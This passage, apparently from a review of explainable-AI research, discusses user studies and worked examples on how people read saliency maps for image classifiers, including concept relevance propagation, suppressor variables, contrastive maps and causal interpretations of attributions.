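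*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat et al., 2022) describes a classifier that estimates people's ages. The classifier assigned three faces to the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and each time the attribution map marked the region around the eyes. A more detailed analysis suggested that the classifier responded to large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the oldest person. In the paper's bird classifiers, the maps nearly always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species.

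### Predicting a classifier from similar examples

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether people can apply what they learn from saliency maps to new photographs. They fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network, to recognise 20 kinds of object, and deliberately kept it below its best possible performance so that it would have weaknesses to find. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, did 14 forward prediction tasks, seven with cats and seven with horses. In each task, they predicted whether the classifier would report the animal in a new photograph. They earned a 50 pence bonus for each correct answer.

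To help them, each task came with 12 training photographs that the network represented similarly to the new photograph. The classifier had correctly reported the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants saw a map from layer-wise relevance propagation next to each example. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of the classifier's ten highest class scores.

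People who saw maps predicted 60.7 percent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for people who didn't. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and equals less than one extra correct answer in 14. The bar charts made no reliable difference. All groups reported similar confidence, typically "slightly confident".

Even 60.7 percent is lower than the 71 percent a participant would have scored by always answering "yes". The classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 new photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four.

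Participants also overestimated how often the classifier would be right, predicting success in 67.3 percent of cases when it was right in 42.9 percent. The researchers chose the 14 photographs, six of which it classified correctly, so the 42.9 percent does not measure its usual accuracy. But participants had seen it fail on half of the examples, so they had reason to predict fewer successes. They predicted its output correctly for 79.4 percent of the photographs it got right, 46.9 percent of those in which it reported an absent animal, and 36.7 percent of those in which it missed an animal. These figures combine people who saw maps with people who did not, so they do not show that maps caused the overestimate.

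If anything, the maps may have reduced it. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give different figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2 and 43.8 percent, without explaining the change. These figures fit the totals if they are the results for people with maps. In that case, people with and without maps did about equally well on the photographs the classifier got right, and the maps helped only on those it got wrong. When the classifier missed an animal, accuracy without maps would have been about 30 percent. This is a reconstruction from the totals, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about separate kinds of output because they did not fully balance the task order and included no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported nothing.

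They considered the maps of missed animals almost useless because these maps usually highlighted very little. A map can mark an ear that raised the score for "cat", but if the score was low because no ear was visible, there is no place to mark, and a person has to notice what is missing.

### The features people named

Before each prediction, participants also listed two or three features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the answers into two groups. The first covered features on or near the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur, outline or a saddle. The second covered general attributes, such as colour, lighting, blur, contrast and background. After leaving out two people who had misunderstood the question, they calculated the share of each person's answers that fell into the first group. It was 83.9 percent with maps and 54.6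 percent without.

People who had seen the maps named legs, tails and bellies more often for horses, and background and colour less often. They had learned to describe the classifier in terms of parts of the animal. This effect was much larger than the effect on their predictions of the classifier's output, which became only slightly more accurate.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that this result might arise because maps lead people to concentrate on highlighted features and give less weight to properties such as contrast or lighting, which may matter just as much. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The result is a share of the features people named, so if one group's share rises, the other's has to fall. People had room for only two or three answers, so someone who added "legs" may have dropped "lighting" without having forgotten it.

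We also don't know whether lighting mattered to this classifier, so the people who left it out may have been right to do so. To find out, someone would have had to brighten or darken the photographs and measure the change in the class scores. Alqaraawi and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that people without maps rely on their preconceptions and blame brightness for errors it did not cause. The two groups of features also don't quite match the distinction between location and property. Trees behind a horse counted as background, and therefore as a general attribute, even though a map can highlight them.

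Knowing where the model responded is more useful when the location nearly reveals which property it responded to, as it does with snow. This may be why, in the later experiments by Colin and colleagues, some maps helped with the huskies and wolves but none helped with the foxes.

### Separating a map into concepts

Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation to add the missing "what". It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. On its way back from the output to the pixels, the relevance goes through the network's feature maps. An ordinary saliency map adds up everything that arrives at a pixel, whichever feature map it came through. Concept relevance propagation lets through only the relevance of one chosen feature map. At the chosen layer, the rule becomes

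$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = m_k \, R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ belongs to the chosen feature map and 0 otherwise. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The result is a separate saliency map for each feature map, and its values add up to that feature map's contribution to the class score.

This can separate properties that share a location. In a photograph of a laptop, Achtibat and colleagues found that the feature maps for round buttons and for keyboard keys responded to overlapping areas. The keys counted towards "laptop" and the round buttons against it, so the two contributions would partly cancel in an ordinary saliency map.

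A separate map still gives only a location, so the method also supplies example images. For each feature map, it finds the photographs in a set where that feature map was most relevant to the class score, crops them and blacks out the irrelevant parts. Older methods choose the photographs that activate the feature map most strongly, but a strong activation may have no influence on the output. In one case, several feature maps responded to a watermark on photographs of safes. The photographs that activated them most strongly suggested that they responded to white strokes in general, while the photographs where they were most relevant suggested the strokes of written characters.

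For an image of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary saliency map highlighted the head, including a black eye and a red stripe. The example images for one of the relevant feature maps were all red, and those for another contained only black or brown eyes. But the dotted pattern on the bird's body contributed the most.

### Recognising a black border

In a September 2022 user study, Achtibat and colleagues compared their method with ordinary saliency maps. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the first network, they put a thick black border around training images from 30 of the classes, so that the border became a shortcut. For the second, they put the border around every image, which made it useless for telling classes apart.

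The researchers established the border's relevance to each network by cropping it from test images. In the images they chose for the study, this lowered the first network's class score by at least 20 percent, and by 31 percent on average. The second network's score changed by less than 2 percent.

The participants were 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each method. Each saw 14 images with explanations, seven from each network, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. One of the methods, SHAP, hides many combinations of patches and averages the effect of each patch on the output.

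| Method | Correct answers (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| Concept relevance propagation | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |

Guessing would have given 50 percent. The Integrated Gradients result is almost the same as the 52 percent Kim and colleagues found with captions. The people who saw these maps were also the most confident, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had read the maps correctly.

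With every method, people were better at recognising the border's influence than at ruling it out. With concept relevance propagation, they recognised it in 89 percent of the cases where it mattered and ruled it out in 73 percent of those where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75 and 53 percent. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM sometimes assigned a lot of relevance to the border for the network that did not use it, so some of the people who wrongly answered "yes" had read the map sensibly.

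The advantage of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is large, but its cause is unclear. Participants in the concept group saw four separate maps, the relevant parts of the image, the example images and a short text label for each concept. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them. Participants could perhaps have answered from the labels alone. A group that saw labels without images, or images without labels, would have shown how much each contributed. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. If they chose that number after seeing the results, the reported significance is exaggerated.

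The study also did not test the distinction between location and property very directly. The researchers told participants which feature to consider, and it was always at the edge of the image. Nobody had to work out whether the network responded to the border's blackness, its straight inner edge or its width. The experiment shows that people can use these richer explanations to judge whether a known feature mattered, but identifying an unknown feature could be much harder.

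### What the example images leave open

Example images help identify the property a model responded to when they share that property but differ in others. If all the examples are red but differ in shape, colour is the obvious candidate. But the examples can't separate properties that occur together in all of them. Eyes are dark and round, so a row of dark eyes fits a feature map for darkness, roundness or the combination. Some images make this overlap unavoidable, as in Two4Two, a set of computer-generated animals, where an animal's colour necessarily covers its shape.

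Achtibat and colleagues show several cases that they could not interpret. For a photograph of a koala, several of the most relevant feature maps highlighted the face, and their examples could have represented fur, eyes or both. For a grey catbird, the examples for one feature map showed grey birds, many with long, straight beaks, so the map may have responded to the colour or to straight lines. They accept that naming a concept is often subjective and that concepts can be misinterpreted.

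For simplicity, the method also assumes that each feature map represents one concept. Achtibat and colleagues recognise that a concept may be spread over several feature maps, and that one feature map may respond to several things. In one VGG-16 layer with 512 feature maps, they needed 58 on average to account for 85 percent of the relevance behind a prediction, though switching off the 14 most relevant was enough to lower the output by 85 percent. Participants in the border study saw four feature maps, which may be enough for recognising a border but are a small part of what the network used.

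There is therefore less ambiguity than with a single heatmap, and an experiment can resolve what remains. Someone who suspects that a feature map responds to dark colours can lighten the eye without changing its shape and run the classifier again.

### How the map is drawn

The same relevance scores can produce different pictures. A heatmap gives every score its own shade. A contour map draws lines through places with equal scores. A binary mask shows only the regions above a threshold, all equally bright, so the threshold can determine whether a viewer sees an eye or a whole head.

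*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared the three kinds of display with 90 participants, 30 for each. Grad-CAM generated the maps from the convolutional network ResNet-50. In each of 60 trials, participants saw one photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of its map, drawn with different thresholds or colour ranges. They selected every version that captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the objects imperfectly because they expected the display to matter most when the fit was in doubt.

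People accepted more versions when the highlight spilled over the object's edges (3.6 of nine) than when it covered only part of the object (2.4). For maps that spilled over, they accepted 4.2 versions with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks. Better overlap also raised acceptance about twice as fast with contours and heatmaps as with masks. Zhao and colleagues infer that people use the shading to disregard weakly relevant areas, which they cannot do with a mask. This is probably right, though the comparison is not entirely even because fewer of the nine masks could have fitted the object. A mask with a very low threshold covers almost the whole photograph, and one with a very high threshold covers almost nothing.

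All of these are judgements of overlap. Zhao and colleagues argue that people make such judgements before they decide anything about the model. For example, a person who sees a highlight cover a beagle may then expect the classifier to answer "beagle". But Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants what the classifier would do, so the experiment does not show that a different display would have changed that expectation.

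Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, did ask participants about the model. They showed 166 graduates in information and communication technology saliency maps for a ResNet50 classifier, generated with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

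Participants' estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, significantly less than with guided backpropagation (20) or LIME (21). Their predictions about individual photographs were wrong 37 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, significantly less often than with LIME (about 40 percent). The error rate for guided backpropagation was in between and did not differ significantly from either. Trust in the classifier and satisfaction with the explanations were similar in all three groups.

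The way the maps were drawn may have contributed to these differences, but the relevance scores also differed. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clear photograph, LIME's patches lay over a faint one, and the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to compensate, but they acknowledge that the overlay may still have made Grad-CAM easier to use. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the three helped.

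Participants with guided backpropagation named more features than participants with LIME. Guided backpropagation draws fine lines that let people pick out individual details, while LIME marks whole patches. Kares and colleagues did not count naming more features as better understanding, because they could not tell which of the named features were relevant. Their instructions may also have encouraged people to fill in details. In the worked example, the map highlights a cat's face and ears, and the interpretation offered is that the classifier focuses on "the face, whiskers and ears". The highlighted area includes the whiskers, but it also includes the eyes, nose and fur, which the interpretation does not mention separately.

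## Highlighted regions as evidence for a class

If the saliency map for "husky" marks an animal's blue eyes, a viewer will probably take the eyes as evidence that the animal is a husky. Calling them evidence could mean that they raise the husky score, that they favour "husky" over a rival such as "wolf", or that huskies in the data have blue eyes more often than other animals do. A feature is class evidence only if it favours the class over a rival. The statistical association in the photographs exists whether or not a classifier uses it. Most saliency maps show only what affects the husky score.

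### Fur that huskies and wolves share

Suppose a classifier has only the classes "husky" and "wolf". Grey fur adds 4 to both scores, and blue eyes add 1 to the husky score only. The table shows what happens when someone covers each feature in a photograph of a husky.

| Photograph | Husky score | Wolf score | Probability of "husky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and eyes visible | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Fur covered | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
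| Eyes covered | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

Covering the fur lowers the husky score by 4, and covering the eyes lowers it by 1, so an occlusion map of that score is bright over the fur and faint over the eyes. The map accurately shows how each region affects the husky score, but the fur doesn't favour "husky" over "wolf". Covering the fur leaves the probability of "husky" at 0.73, while covering the eyes makes the two classes equally probable.

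If the map showed the drop in probability instead of the drop in score, the fur would get a relevance of 0 and the eyes 0.23. That solves the problem here only because "wolf" is the only other class. If we add a third class, "goldfish", whose score is always 0, the probability of "husky" is still 0.73, but covering the fur now lowers it to 0.58 because the fur had helped to rule out "goldfish". Covering the eyes still lowers it to 0.50. The fur is evidence for "husky" over "goldfish" but not over "wolf", and a single drop in probability combines the two comparisons.

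### Evidence against the class

Many saliency maps also do not show whether a region counts for or against a class. Suppose the animal has drooping ears, which lower the husky score by 2 and the wolf score by 5. The ears favour "husky" over "wolf" by 3 points, even though they lower the husky score. With the ears included, the husky score is 3, the wolf score is −1, and the probability of "husky" rises to 0.98.

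| What the map does with negative values | Ears in the husky map | Ears in the wolf map | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | −2 | −5 | The ears count against both, and more against "wolf" |
| Sets them to zero, as in Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | The ears are irrelevant |
| Drops the minus sign, as in many gradient maps | 2 | 5 | The ears are evidence for "wolf" |

Someone who compares two maps without signs could conclude the opposite of the truth, even though the size of every value is correct. Signed maps prevent this mistake, but a viewer still needs the map for the rival class, because the husky map alone would show only that the ears are evidence against "husky".

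### A wall that corrects for the light

A classifier may depend on a feature that has no association with any class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem in brain recordings. One sensor picks up a signal of interest $z$ mixed with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

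$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

If $d$ is independent of $z$, the second sensor alone contains no information about $z$. Yet the best way to recover $z$ is to calculate $x_1 - x_2$, which gives both sensors weights of equal size. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor, because a model can use it to remove noise from another feature.

The same could happen in a photograph. Suppose a classifier separates pale dogs ($z = 1$) from dark dogs ($z = -1$), all photographed in front of the same wall. The brightness of the coat, $x_1$, depends on the dog and the light, and the brightness of the wall, $x_2$, depends only on the light. Both are measured relative to an average level, so they can be negative. The score for "pale" is $x_1 - x_2$. Integrated Gradients, with average brightness as the baseline, gives the following relevances for the same pale dog.

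| Light | Coat brightness | Wall brightness | Score | Relevance of coat | Relevance of wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($d = 2$) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Dim ($d = -2$) | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In dim light, the map shows the wall as the only evidence for "pale" and the dog's coat as evidence against it. This accurately describes the calculation. The coat looks dark, and the classifier compensates because the wall looks dark too. But a viewer would be wrong to conclude that pale dogs tend to stand in front of dark walls, since the wall looks the same whether or not the dog is pale.

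A suppressor can receive more weight than the informative feature. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues simulated two classes that differ in one channel but not in the other. The informative channel alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the uninformative one 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reached 0.92, and it gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

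In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the class. They calculated how much importance common methods assign to two features, one of them a suppressor, when the best possible linear classifier uses them. The gradient gave the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. So did pixel flipping, which removes features and measures how much the classifier's error grows. In the dog example, removing the wall changes the score from $z$ to $z + d$, so the average squared error rises from zero to the variance of $d$.

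A map that left out the wall would do worse on pixel flipping, which researchers often use to test whether a map is faithful. Wilming and colleagues nevertheless see marking the wall as a limitation of the methods, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) likewise lists gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the "suppressor attributors". Marking the wall is a defect if the map is supposed to show which features go with the class. If the map is meant to describe the classifier, marking the wall is correct, and the reader is wrong to take it as a statement about dogs and walls.

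For linear models, Haufe and colleagues find the associated features by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. In the dog example, the output is $z$, so the coat gets the variance of $z$ and the wall gets zero. Unlike the weights, these covariances don't show that the classifier needs the wall, so they can only supplement the weights.

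More elaborate attribution doesn't remove the problem. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) examines Shapley values, the kind of average on which SHAP is based. In its example, a doctor predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates in their breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The formula predicts a reading of 125 both for a healthy patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100 and for a diabetic patient who ate nothing. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because the breakfast could explain the reading. The breakfast's Shapley value is therefore negative, which someone could misread as a sign that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

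Martin and Haufe recommend a version of Shapley values that uses a causal diagram of the data. In their example, this version correctly gives the breakfast no importance. Such a diagram would be hard to draw for the pixels of a photograph.

They also point out that checking each feature separately for an association can miss relevant features. Their example is a target that equals the product of two independent features, $Y = X_1 X_2$. The example doesn't quite work with the values they use, 0 and 1, because $Y$ is never 1 when $X_1$ is 0 but is 1 half the time when $X_1$ is 1. It does work with the values −1 and 1, because one feature alone then gives no information about $Y$, while both together determine it. The same is true of a classifier that detects whether two patches have the same colour. Neither patch alone is associated with the class, but both are clearly relevant.

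### Watermarks that mean nothing

In these examples, the attributions follow from the classifier's formula. *Feature salience* tested whether attributions for trained networks depend more on what the network has learned about a feature or on how conspicuous the feature is. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was no clue. The third had no watermarks.

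The networks did learn different things. The researchers measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. For the networks trained with the informative watermark, this probability was 0.92 on similar data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in cats and dogs. For the networks trained with the uninformative watermark, it was 0.89 on both kinds of data.

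The maps hardly reflected this difference. In test photographs with a watermark, its pixels received about twice the average relevance, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. Without the watermark, the same area received about the average. The table compares the networks trained with the informative and the uninformative watermark and shows how much of the variation in the area's relevance each factor explains.

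| Attribution method | Watermark present in the photograph (%) | Watermark informative in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε rule) | 70 | 3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (αβ rule) | 67 | 3 |

An edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the network, also responded to the watermark. The watermark's presence explained 39 percent of the variation in the filter's output for that area.

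The researchers then reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright, and trained the networks again. The photographs looked the same, and the networks performed equally well. But Gradient SHAP and the ε rule now gave the watermarked area less relevance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained on watermarked images. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the area more relevance when the watermark was present.

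Some of this probably comes from using zero as the baseline, which favours pixels with large values. The salience these methods assign therefore depends partly on how the software stores brightness.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of the data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles, so darkness was as much a clue to "animal" as brightness was to "vehicle". In another, they darkened and brightened equal shares of both classes. They stored hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels and measured the share of relevance that each method gave to lightness. With four of the five methods, this share rose for brightened photographs but fell for darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. Only deconvolution gave lightness more relevance in both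 brightened and darkened photographs, and only for networks that had learned lightness as a clue.

These results are a strong reason not to treat a highlighted watermark as proof that a network associates it with a class, but they don't show that all the highlights were wrong. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most relevance, but their performance also fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half of the photographs had one, so highlighting it may have been partly accurate. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also use them as suppressors, to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. *Feature salience* notes that correcting such a network would be unnecessary and could make it worse.

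The researchers also took the absolute value of every relevance score. A watermark that consistently counted towards "dog" would then look the same as one that counted towards "dog" in some pixels and "cat" in others. Signed scores might have separated the networks better. The experiments covered one simple type of network and used the attribution methods' default settings. They also had no participants, so they show how maps can mislead people but not how often they do.

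### Guessing the label from the map

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people work out which class a network predicted. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph that a convolutional network had labelled wrongly, along with the correct label, and had to pick the network's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from a method that keeps only the most important 20, 40 or 50 percent of the image.

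In the first experiment, workers with maps chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for workers without them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Workers with maps again did worse, choosing correctly 63 percent of the time compared with 73 percent. Guessing would have given 20 percent.

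Shen and Huang sorted the photographs by the likely cause of the network's error. These are the results of the second experiment.

| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Correct with maps (%) | Correct without maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57 | 52 |
| It labelled another object in the photograph | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| It chose a class that looks similar | 112 | 66 | 84 |
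| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41 | 59 |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67 | 77 |

Photographs in which the network mistook the object for a similar-looking class account for nearly all of the net loss. These were easy without maps, because only one of the five options was likely to resemble the object. If a network mistakes a husky for a malamute and the other options are a toaster, a pier, a violin and a mushroom, people can pick the malamute without knowing anything about the network. The maps may have drawn people away from choosing by resemblance and towards details that fitted several options. Shen and Huang did not test this explanation.

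Cases involving the surroundings better test whether people can read highlighted regions as evidence for a class. In one example, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although it had no curtain. A map could help only if a worker saw which part of the bathroom was bright and thought of the class that usually goes with it. The maps lowered accuracy here too, although there were only 18 such photographs. Accuracy was slightly higher with maps for parts of objects and for other objects in the scene, where location is more informative, but these differences were not statistically significant.

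The experiment shows that people did not reliably infer which class a highlighted region supported. It can't show whether they could distinguish evidence for the chosen class from evidence shared with a close rival, because random answer options rarely include a close rival. Everyone in the map condition saw all five maps together, so the harm may have come from one of the maps or from the clutter of seeing five at once.

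### Comparing the maps of four classes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did include closely competing classes. For each photograph, participants saw four maps, each for a different class that was correct or that the model scored as likely. The researchers left out the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted and the class they thought was correct. Each experiment had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk, and the photographs came from a collection of 200 bird species or from ImageNet.

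The maps came from Grad-CAM, applied to a convolutional network, and from BagNet, a convolutional model designed to be easier to explain. BagNet scores small patches of the photograph separately for each class, adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest total. Its maps show these patch scores, so participants could in principle identify BagNet's prediction by choosing the map with the most red and the least blue.

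| Correct choices (%), with 25 expected by chance | Birds, Grad-CAM | Birds, BagNet | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, when the model was right | 69.2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| Model's prediction, when the model was wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| Correct class, when the model was right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 38.4 |
| Correct class, when the model was wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |

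Even with BagNet, people identified the model's prediction at most half the time. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look alike to people. The husky example shows why this can happen even if the maps are accurate. The husky map has 4 for the fur and 1 for the eyes, and the wolf map has 4 and 0. The maps look nearly the same because they differ only at the eyes, which are a small, faint area.

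People did better with Grad-CAM, although its maps provide no such rule. A Grad-CAM map shows which parts of the image a class score comes from, but not how high the score is. Participants' choices had no meaningful relationship with how well the maps located the object, so a preference for maps with a neat blob on the bird does not seem to explain them. It is unclear how participants chose.

Müller objects that beating chance is a weak test, because only the maps distinguished the four options. Kim, Meister and colleagues defend the comparison on the same grounds, since people without maps or class names could only have guessed. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether the maps contain usable information. But without the names, participants could only compare how the maps looked, and could not consider whether blue eyes are a reason to say "husky" and not "wolf". HIVE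 therefore shows that people have trouble seeing which of several classes the evidence favours, but not how they would interpret that evidence if they knew the classes.

In some of the ImageNet experiments, Kim, Meister and colleagues also showed people the photograph's correct label. This slightly lowered the share who picked the correct class when the model was right, from 51.2 to 49.2 percent with Grad-CAM and from 38.4 to 34.8 percent with BagNet. They suggest that the label led people to prefer maps that neatly covered the named object, although neat coverage is not a good guide to which class has the most evidence.

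HIVE also tested two models that compare parts of a photograph with typical patches from the training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this test because participants did not see the strength of each match, which these models use to classify. The criticism doesn't affect the BagNet result, where the maps showed the strength of the evidence.

### Maps of the difference between two classes

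If people can't see the difference between two maps, a computer can calculate it. A contrastive map explains the husky score minus the wolf score instead of the husky score alone. In the husky example, the fur gets 4 − 4 = 0 and the eyes get 1 − 0 = 1, so the map highlights the eyes but not the fur. The drooping ears get −2 − (−5) = 3, which correctly marks them as evidence for "husky" over "wolf".

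Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that people misinterpret saliency maps partly because nobody tells them which question a map answers. They sort the questions in two ways. A question can be about one class or about one class as opposed to another, and it can concern a narrow class, such as "husky", or a group, such as "dog". To answer each question, they apply an attribution method to a different combination of class scores. If husky and wolf form a group, the simple example gives these relevances:

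| Question | What the map explains | Fur | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "husky"? | Husky score | 4 | 1 |
| Why "husky" and not "wolf"? | Husky score − wolf score | 0 | 1 |
| Why this group of animals? | Husky score + wolf score | 8 | 1 |

The fur is the main reason the classifier assigns the image to the group, but it doesn't help distinguish the husky from the group's other members. A viewer who isn't told which choice the highlighting explains can't know whether a bright patch of fur is evidence for the group or for the husky.

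For Grad-CAM, the change is small. The method calculates its weights from the gradient of the score difference, and because gradients subtract like the scores themselves, the result is

$$M = \sum_k \left( \alpha_k^{\text{husky}} - \alpha_k^{\text{wolf}} \right) A^k$$

with the feature maps $A^k$ and weights $\alpha_k$ of ordinary Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues keep the negative values, so that the map can also show what favours the wolf. A person can't reconstruct this map by comparing two finished Grad-CAM pictures. The ears would be dark in both, and the evidence they provide would be lost.

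One of their extensions is questionable. To explain why the classifier chose one class over a group of others, they subtract the sum of the group's scores from the score of the chosen class. Suppose grey fur adds 4 points to the score for "husky" and 4 points to the score of each of three animals in the group. The fur then receives 4 − 12 = −8 in the map for "husky", which makes it look like strong evidence against the husky. Yet covering the fur would lower all four scores equally and leave every probability unchanged. Subtracting the average of the group's scores instead would correctly give the fur zero.

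Elisha and colleagues tested maps for their questions on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. To evaluate a contrastive map, they blacked out the marked regions in steps, from 10 to 90 percent of the image, and measured the gap between the two classes' probabilities. A method that three of the four authors had helped develop did best, followed by Grad-CAM among the methods for convolutional networks, with Integrated Gradients last.

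These comparisons rank attribution methods that the researchers had already adapted to the question. They don't include an ordinary map's score on the same contrastive measure, so they don't show how much asking the contrastive question helps. The researchers also used different formulas for groups and single classes, so the higher scores they report for groups don't support their inference that groups are easier to explain.

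Contrastive maps are still the right tool for finding class evidence because they calculate the quantity the viewer wants. But they don't show whether a feature is statistically associated with the class. If the score for "dark" in the dog example is the negative of the score for "pale", their difference is $2(x_1 - x_2)$, and the wall keeps as much weight as the coat. Contrastive maps also don't show which property of a region mattered. In the fox task of Colin and colleagues, subtracting the maps could remove what the two species share, but the result would still show only a location.

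Elisha and colleagues did not test human participants, so we don't know whether people read contrastive maps better. Viewers may also make a new mistake with these maps. In the map for "husky" and not "wolf", the fur and the background are both dark. A viewer who forgets the comparison with "wolf" may conclude that the classifier ignored the fur, although the fur contributed 4 of the 5 points in the husky score.

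## Highlighted regions as causes

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and the saliency map highlights a hospital's watermark in the corner. Someone who calls the watermark the cause could mean that the model would have given a different label without it, which erasing the watermark would test. They could also mean that the highlighted feature causes the disease itself, as an infection does. The first claim may well be true, but the second is false because erasing the watermark wouldn't change the patient's condition.

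Conversely, feathers are part of what makes an animal a bird, but a classifier that recognises birds by the sky behind them would give the same answer if someone painted over the feathers in the image.

Sarpong and Commey list three causal statements from applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's relevance, and that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. The first two are about the model, and the third is about the world. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of the three without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That seems too strict for the first two, since anyone who can run the classifier can alter the image and compare the outputs.

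### A car with two wheels

Altering one region at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a classifier has one detector for a car's front wheel and one for its back wheel, and the score for "car" is the larger of the two:

$$S_{\text{car}} = \max(w_1, w_2)$$

Each detector outputs 1 if its wheel is visible and 0 if the wheel is covered. The score is 1 when both wheels are visible, stays at 1 when only one is covered, and falls to 0 when both are covered. Occluding one region at a time therefore gives each wheel a relevance of 0, so the map is blank even though the score depends only on the wheels.

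Shapley values average the effect of adding a wheel over every order in which the wheels could appear. The wheel that comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each wheel comes first in half of the orders, so its value is

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two values add up to the score, but a value of one half doesn't mean that covering a wheel halves the score. The table compares this classifier with two others that use the same detectors.

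| Score for "car" | Score with one wheel covered | Occlusion relevance of each wheel | Shapley value of each wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same for all three classifiers, so a viewer can't tell from them what would happen if a lamp post hid one of the wheels.

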